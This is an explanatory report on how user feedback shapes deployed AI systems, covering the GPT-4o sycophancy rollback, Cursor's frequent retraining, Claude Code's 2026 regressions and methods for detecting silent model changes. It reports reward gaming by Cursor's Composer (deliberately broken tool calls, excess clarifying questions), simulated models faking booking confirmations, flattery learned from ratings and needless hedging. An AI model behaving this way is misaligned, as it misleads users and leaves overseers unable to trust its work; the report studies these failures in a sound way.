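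The remedies tested helped less than expected. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

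The obvious weakness is that the researchers simulated the users and designed some to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that even a few such people among real users would be enough to cause the same problem. Repeating the test with vulnerable people would be hard to justify, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

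Nie and colleagues later decided against training Meta's characters directly on predicted user reactions, partly because users rated flattery highly. OpenAI added users' ratings to its training rewards, and in April 2025 it released the resulting model to about 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's 2 May account, this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

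OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model generally looked good, and so did a small A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI tried several candidates on users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily with it than with the others.

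According to OpenAI's milder account, the model "felt" slightly off to some expert testers, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI released it anyway because its metrics were good. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

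The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, and that model does well on a test based on the same ratings.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once about absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More worryingly, the model also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

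By Sunday OpenAI had realized that something was wrong, so it patched the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. Fortune reported that by Tuesday afternoon all free users had the old model again, and that Sam Altman hoped paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI is certain about what it added, what its tests showed and what it decided, but much less certain about the cause. In its account of 2 May, it calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" made the shift larger. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. A study by Jain and colleagues later that year linked memory profiles to more agreement, which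 suggests that the effect of memory was worth investigating.

Other accounts are more definite. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This makes the ratings the most likely cause. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions would test this directly, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test.

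The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either, and the people who had complained got a less extreme version of the same fault. The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman had described the last couple of updates as too "sycophant-y". According to the Times, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

What happened with GPT-4o somewhat resembles the simulation by Williams and colleagues. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and Altman wrote that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". But there is no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to identify these people. It flattered users widely, which is probably why OpenAI heard about it within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users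 might have stayed in service much longer.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test some updates with volunteers first and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It released GPT-5 that August. The new model was less validating, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress, but OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because some users missed it.

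The commercial reasons for training on approval remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a December memo.

User signals had already contributed a lot to GPT-4o's popularity. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people involved in the model's training described an approach called "local user preference optimization". It used head-to-head comparisons between answers, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science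 and reasoning, so a model can become much more popular without becoming noticeably more capable.

### Retraining a coding model every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' behaviour far more often than OpenAI or Meta did in 2025. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it.

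Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. These figures imply that people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored fewer.

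Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns people's reactions into rewards, and updates the model's weights. It runs tests to check that nothing important has got worse, then releases the new version. Because the cycle is so short, the feedback is nearly always about the current model or one very close to it. Nie and colleagues found that feedback on older versions was less useful.

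In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margin of error for them.

Composer also found two ways to game the reward:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading a file. The model learned to send a broken request on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.
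- **Too many questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

At Meta, by contrast, training on users' ratings would have discouraged clarifying questions. Whether a model asks too many questions or too few can depend on a detail of how the company counts feedback, which no user would have complained about directly.

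Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people with work to do notice when a model doesn't help. They add the condition "if our reward truly captures what users want". Both tricks worked because the reward didn't capture this. Cursor found the second trick through its own monitoring, before the model had largely stopped editing.

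### Why coding is easier than conversation

Programmers can run the code a model writes, and a friendly explanation won't make them keep code that crashes, so an edit that stays in a project is fairly good evidence that it was useful. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT often reflects only how an answer reads. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up and find out a year later that it was bad advice.

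Cursor also benefits from timing because it usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit and can check each new version on coding tasks before release. OpenAI also had maths and coding tests in April 2025, but its release process didn't use any test to measure flattery. Such a test is harder to write because people disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins.

Coding feedback can still miss bad edits. An edit can stay in a project because nobody has read it carefully, and a security flaw may cause no visible trouble for months. Training a model on whether its edits survive would reward it in both cases.

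Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours without supervision, but clearer, because users will be judging a finished job instead of a single edit. It is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A company's programmers could then influence the weights of the model they use without changing it for everyone else.

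## When have user complaints changed a deployed system?

Training on feedback changes a model through thousands of small signals. A complaint can also change a system more directly, if someone at the company reads it, recognises a fault and fixes it. The best-documented examples involve ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In each case, users objected to a recent change, and the company at least partly reversed it.

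### Claude Code, March and April 2026

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 into Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to "high". Some users then complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic responded on 4 March by lowering the default to "medium", according to its 23 April account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In the company's own tests, the model at "medium" was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks.

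Other users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the effort setting easier to find by adding start-up notices and a selector, but most people stayed on medium effort. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

By then Anthropic had introduced a second problem. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context as a record of why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn. The model continued working without that reasoning, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

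The third change came on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a wordier model. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop linked to the added line, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. None of the three changes altered the model's weights.

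Anthropic had started looking into the reports in early March, but at first it couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form one pattern. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic called this a corner case, but some customers used such sessions routinely. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he did more prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

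### The audit and Anthropic's first response

The most detailed complaint was an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted to Anthropic's GitHub page. *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?* dates the post to 2 April, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as writing that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". The GitHub user benvanik published the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) and said that Claude had written it from benvanik's own logs.

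The logs covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that the model hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

These figures are good evidence that the tool was behaving differently for this user, but they fit Anthropic's explanation poorly. The ratio had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, about two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The user's work also changed in early March, when benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects.

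Benvanik blamed shorter reasoning, but the analysis had to estimate its length indirectly because Anthropic had begun to hide the full text. Another possible cause is "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason. Its timing fits better, since Anthropic introduced it with Opus 4.6 in early February, but the company didn't list it among the causes.

Anthropic's first public response was mostly defensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on 14 April that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had lowered the default in response to complaints that Claude used too many tokens, and had told users about it in a pop-up. In reply to the audit, he said that Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning but not reduced it.

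Cherny was more helpful when he had specific conversations to examine. On the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, he read five transcripts that a user had submitted through the feedback system. The sessions were already set to high effort, so the lower default couldn't explain the errors. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. One person who tried it reported a huge improvement, but another kept getting poor results. Several commenters asked why the GitHub complaint was still closed if Anthropic was investigating a fault.

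By the time Anthropic published its full account, many users were angry about how long it had taken. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes people who felt "gaslit" because the company had seemed to blame them. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company denied ever degrading its models on purpose and rejected the claim that it had not been open. But it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and all three changes were meant to make Claude Code use fewer tokens or less computing power. Anthropic's account of what went wrong is convincing, but outsiders can't tell how much a shortage of computing power influenced its decisions.

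Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It credited the fixes to people who had used the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI had removed it because it wanted one system that would choose the right model automatically. Reversing the decision was easy because OpenAI still had the weights and only had to put GPT-4o back in ChatGPT's model menu.

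OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. But even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the menu, users who selected it didn't always get its replies, because OpenAI began rerouting some emotional messages to other models in September 2025.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Subscribers had won about six more months of access. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

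OpenAI justified the retirement partly by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how much people wanted the model, because free users couldn't choose it and subscribers had to pick it over the default. It could also represent 900,000 people, if applied to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported that April.

The protest also had longer-lasting effects. OpenAI said the feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customise ChatGPT, such as the warmth and enthusiasm controls. These controls remained after GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026. People who missed GPT-4o could ask a newer model to be warmer, but they couldn't get GPT-4o itself back.

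OpenAI gave more notice of later retirements too. It first removed GPT-4o without warning, then gave 15 days' notice the second time. In May 2026, it gave users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The protest seems likely to have contributed to the longer notice, though OpenAI hasn't said so. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that AI companies should give users control where possible and otherwise be transparent.

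### ChatGPT and users' names

In September 2026, ChatGPT users complained that it was starting nearly every reply with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in November, other users complained that ChatGPT had stopped using their names altogether.

*OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) dates the new model's arrival in ordinary chats to about 24 November. Two days later, a user posted on X that ChatGPT hadn't used their name in six conversations, despite knowing it. On 7 December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel announced a fix and thanked the user for flagging the problem. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes Bleuel's explanation that OpenAI had asked "the previous model" to use names less and had "overcorrected".

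Bleuel didn't say which part of the system OpenAI had changed. An instruction written for the earlier model may have stayed in the system prompt, and GPT-6.2 may have followed it too strictly. OpenAI had advertised the new model as better at following instructions, so this is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. After its own trouble in April, Anthropic tried to prevent a similar mistake by telling developers to make sure that a change meant for one model applied only to that model.

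When users pressed ChatGPT about the missing names, it told some of them that it had instructions not to use names unless asked. In this case, its explanation was broadly right. The official notes would have been less useful, because Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's entries up to 24 November, doesn't mention names.

The fix was still reaching users on 8 December, and Banasiak (2026) reported in *ChatGPT znów będzie używał Twojego imienia. OpenAI przyznaje się do błędu* that OpenAI had given no date for completing the rollout, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI has found a frequency of name use that most people like.

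### How the cases compare

The table adds the rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

| | Sycophantic GPT-4o | GPT-4o removed | Claude Code | Names in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complaints | April 2025, almost at once | August 2025, at GPT-5's launch | Early March 2026 | September 2026 (too many names), late November (too few) |
| First response | Altman promised fixes that week | Restored the model for subscribers | Defended the lower effort setting and made it easier to change | Told the model to use names less |
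| Cause | A model update, with ratings probably the main factor | A decision to replace older models | Two deliberate changes and a bug | An overcorrection |
| Part changed in the fix | System prompt, then weights | Menu of models | Default setting, product code and system prompt | Not disclosed |
| Main known route | Public posts | Public protest and subscribers' feedback | /feedback command, GitHub and other public posts | A post on X |
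| Time to the fix | About 5 days from release to full rollback for free users | Days | 34, 15 and 4 days from the three changes | 11 days from the X post to the start of the fix |

Each of these complaints was about a recent change that many people noticed at about the same time. The company could undo most of the changes without training a new model. The sycophancy rollback involved the weights, but OpenAI did it by restoring an earlier version.

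The Claude Code fixes took longer mainly because Anthropic had trouble finding the causes. It removed the harmful line from the system prompt immediately after identifying it. A report that helps engineers reproduce a fault can therefore save more time than another angry post, although angry posts may persuade them to start looking.

Complaints that require a model to behave in a new way take much longer to resolve. In April 2025 Fortune quoted Altman promising some fixes for GPT-4o's flattery the same day and others that week. But 18 months later, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI was still updating GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language". That update covered free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who weren't signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro unchanged.

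There is no evidence that the thumbs-down button led to any of these fixes, though OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about it to rule that out. The closest example of a feedback button that worked is Claude Code's /feedback command, which gave Anthropic whole transcripts to examine.

### How much can these cases prove?

A fix that follows a complaint may have had another cause. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because its automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In January 2026, it accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time while shortening some of the model's other thinking times, and corrected this on 4 February. OpenAI didn't explain how it found the mistake, so outsiders can't tell whether complaints played a part. The evidence is stronger for Claude Code and for names, because the companies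 credited users.

Successful complaints are also much easier to find than failed ones, because companies announce their fixes but rarely publish the reports they ignored. Suppose users report 1,000 faults, and a company fixes 50 of them but publicly credits users for only five. Someone who studied just those five would think complaints always work, when the real success rate is 5%.

Users whose complaints are heard may want different things from other users. Benvanik sent 5,701 prompts in March, about 200 on each active day, and ran many agents at once on difficult systems programming. Someone who works this way can detect a problem that casual users would miss, but may also care far more about long reasoning than they do. Most Claude Code users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic had advertised the alternative. Anthropic changed the default for all of them, though they may have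 liked the faster answers or never noticed the choice.

A change that satisfies some users can therefore prompt complaints from others. The lower effort setting was a response to complaints about delays, and raising it again presumably brought some of those delays back. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with GPT-4o. Its flattery annoyed users in April 2025, but in August others fought to keep its warmth. In the names case, users made opposite complaints within three months. Some people don't want ChatGPT to use their name at all. In the OpenAI forum thread *Stop using my personal name*, a user objected that a name from their billing account was appearing in code and documents, and couldn't find a setting to prevent it.

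Kind phrases can have the same problem. In *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, a user describes telling ChatGPT that doctors had blamed a physical illness on their mental health. ChatGPT kept reassuring them with "you're not crazy", which they found insulting because the repetition implied the opposite. Someone else might find the phrase comforting if they heard it once. Changing this for all users would be a crude solution, but a setting or memory could help the person who objected, if the model followed it reliably.

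### Complaints that brought no clear change

The clearest example of a company refusing users' requests is OpenAI's second retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought the model back in August after users asked for it, but retired it again in February, despite acknowledging that this would frustrate some users. By then, it had newer models to offer and could point to low use of GPT-4o.

In 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting "dumber". OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Those users may have been wrong. But Anthropic's early responses to complaints about Claude Code were also dismissive, and it later found three real problems, so a company's initial denial doesn't prove that users are wrong.

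Even a detailed postmortem can leave complaints unresolved. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes users who objected that Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs, and Anthropic didn't address it in its postmortem. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user may have misunderstood, since Anthropic had promised to remove one line and other instructions about length could have remained.

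Over-caution is a more persistent example. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers, and in March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said had fewer needless caveats because of user feedback. A user of the later GPT-5.5 Instant still complained of "extreme hedging" in *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, and claimed that OpenAI's forum was locking most such threads. One person's experience doesn't rule out an average improvement, but the changes evidently didn't solve the problem for every user.

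Some faults are too subtle to draw many complaints. In *Two habits of ChatGPT 5.5 that significantly worsen the experience*, a user who had brainstormed creative projects with ChatGPT for years complained that it often missed the main point of a message and answered only its most obvious part. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 without listing a fix for this problem in its release notes.

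The forum post *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior* reports that characters in GPT-5.6's fictional conversations kept seizing on one word from the previous line, even when the user told the model to avoid this. To rule out influence from other chats in the same project, the user repeated the test in three separate temporary chats, at three levels of reasoning, and the pattern appeared in all of them. OpenAI's release notes up to 24 November mention no fix. The company plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, so the user may have to start again with a newer model.

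## How can a user tell whether the system has changed?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to produce fewer "bullet-heavy" answers but kept the model's name. A ChatGPT user who gave several bulleted answers a thumbs-down in May and saw fewer bullets in June might credit those ratings, which may have contributed slightly to the update, or not at all.

Several other causes would look the same from the chat window. The system may have saved a complaint about lists to memory, or sent the user's messages to a different model. In spring 2026, for example, ChatGPT switched paying users to GPT-5.4 mini once they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The user may also have asked for different things, and answers with recipes tend to contain more lists than emails do. Because sampling is random, a fault can also become rarer for a while by chance.

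Impressions are also unreliable. When many people thought GPT-4 was getting worse in 2023, Willison (2023) suspected that they were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But users are sometimes right, as they were about Claude Code in 2026, so it helps to count how often the system fails.

### How many answers does it take?

If a model follows a saved setting in 9 of 10 trials, the best estimate of its success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%. A user therefore can't tell from ten trials whether the setting fails 2% of the time or 40%.

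Comparing two periods takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. If p₁ is the fault's rate before the suspected change and p₂ is its rate afterwards, the number of answers needed in each period is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). For a fall from 30% to 20%, n is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 290. The user would need that many answers from before the change and the same number from after it.

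If the fault rate fell from 30% to 20%, a user who checked only 20 answers in each period would expect about six faults and then four. But even if the rate had stayed at 30%, the second batch would contain at least two fewer faults than the first about 30% of the time. Larger changes are much easier to detect, and about 20 answers in each period are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 20%. An ordinary user can therefore realistically check whether a common fault has mostly gone, but not whether it has become slightly rarer.

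### A test that a user can run

1. Write five to ten prompts that often produce the fault, and save their exact wording.
2. Set a scoring rule before looking at any answers. "Any line that starts with a bullet counts as a fault" is better than "too many lists", which leaves room for wishful scoring.
3. Start a fresh chat for every run, with memory off and the same model, thinking level and tools each time. Turn custom instructions off too, unless one of them is what you are testing.
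4. Run each prompt several times, and use the same number of runs in both periods. Spread them out, because a long session could reach a usage limit and bring in a smaller model.
5. Save every answer with the date and the model name on the screen.
6. Repeat the whole test later and compare the totals. If possible, have somebody score the answers without knowing which batch they came from.

It also helps to run the first batch twice in the same week, because the difference between the runs shows roughly how much the results vary when the system probably hasn't changed.

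Even a clear result applies only to the prompts tested, and 290 answers to ten prompts are weaker evidence about everyday use than answers to 290 different prompts would be. The test also can't detect a hidden switch between models or show whether the user's account is in an A/B test. A friend who never reported the fault could run the same prompts. If the fault becomes rarer on both accounts, the first user's memory and settings are probably not the cause. But the friend's results can't show whether the report led to the change, because an update would reach both accounts whether or not the report prompted it.

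### The GPT-4 study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some results looked alarming. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

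The June version of GPT-4 scored lower on coding than the March version because it put extra marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the time, against 52% for the March version, so GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems. The new format could still break software that expected bare code, and it went against an instruction to give only the code.

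The result on prime numbers is more disputed. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the original test used only prime numbers, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes". It also tested composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It concluded that neither version could do the task.

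The 84% and 51% figures come from a later test with equal numbers of primes and composites, in which the March version still did much better. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as 16,450, which is even. The June version also no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

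The researchers' opinion survey controlled better for chance by running the same version twice. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7% between two runs of the June one. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A user's favourite prompt can therefore stop working even when a model's overall score hardly changes.

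### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Developers can often reduce the randomness of sampling with a setting called temperature. Even at zero, where the program always picks the most likely token, the same prompt often produces different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

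Because of rounding, a user can get a different answer to the same prompt just because the service is busier. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

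When sampling is random, these small shifts also change the odds of each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1.

Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers by making the arithmetic independent of batch size, but in a speed test its best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for repeatable output slowed the whole batch by 56%. That slowdown may be why few services offer the option.

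A company can also change a system's answers without changing the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. A user who sees worse answers may therefore be right that the service has changed, even if the company truthfully says the model hasn't.

### Detecting changes from outside

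Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a service is running the model it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared services that offered Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. They collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources. Their software lined up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which the characters matched. It then calculated:

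distance = average match within the service's answers + average match within the reference answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose answers from the same source match at 30% of positions on average, but answers from different sources match at 22%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16, whereas two identical sources should score close to zero. To check whether 0.16 could be due to chance, the software can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

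In trials with known alterations, such as quantization, the test had a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, each being one company's version of one model, and each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this conflict of interest.

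The same test can compare one service on two dates, but running it every hour would be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) described a much cheaper method for services that report token probabilities. They sent just the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

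The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so the researchers asked some of the companies. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

For the many services that don't report probabilities, which are the majority, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts where a model's top two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts to produce only one. In 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these: the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

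Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. The same paper mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If the faults affected requests at random, someone who ran a prompt five times at the peak would have had about a 42% chance of missing them (0.84⁵).

A company could also save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to catch this by looking for individual answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write, since honest differences in settings mostly shift all the answers together. But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company might recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the real model. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. *Real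 Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial "shadow" services and found that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. It also cautions that a pass applies only to the answers tested.

These studies tested APIs. The methods that need fewer queries rely on token probabilities or a temperature setting, which ordinary chat apps don't offer, so a ChatGPT user would have to collect many answers instead.

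### What would make this easier?

Companies could spare users most of the work of detecting changes by identifying the version behind each answer, keeping a dated log of changes in behaviour, and leaving old versions available. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked for these measures at nine companies that sell access to models, seven of which also run a comparable chatbot. They found that the companies provided much more of this to developers than to chat users.

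| What would help | Developers using an API | People using a chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | All nine companies offer versioned identifiers | None of the seven names the dated version behind its chatbot |
| Change log | Eight of nine publish one, mostly about launches and prices | Only Mistral carries chatbot model updates into its developer log, though OpenAI has separate notes for ChatGPT |
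| Old versions | Often available until an announced shutdown date | Available only while they remain in the menu |

Even developers have to choose their identifier carefully. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that "gpt-5.6" points to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only two of the nine companies publish a central list of which model each general name points to. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users asked for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model. The model was available only as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI could change at any time.

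Access to an old version is especially useful to someone who notices a fault late and has no earlier test results, because they can run the old and new versions and compare them. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model in the API, so developers could still make this comparison. A chat user could pay for API access too, but the API doesn't include ChatGPT's system prompt, and that alone might change the answers.

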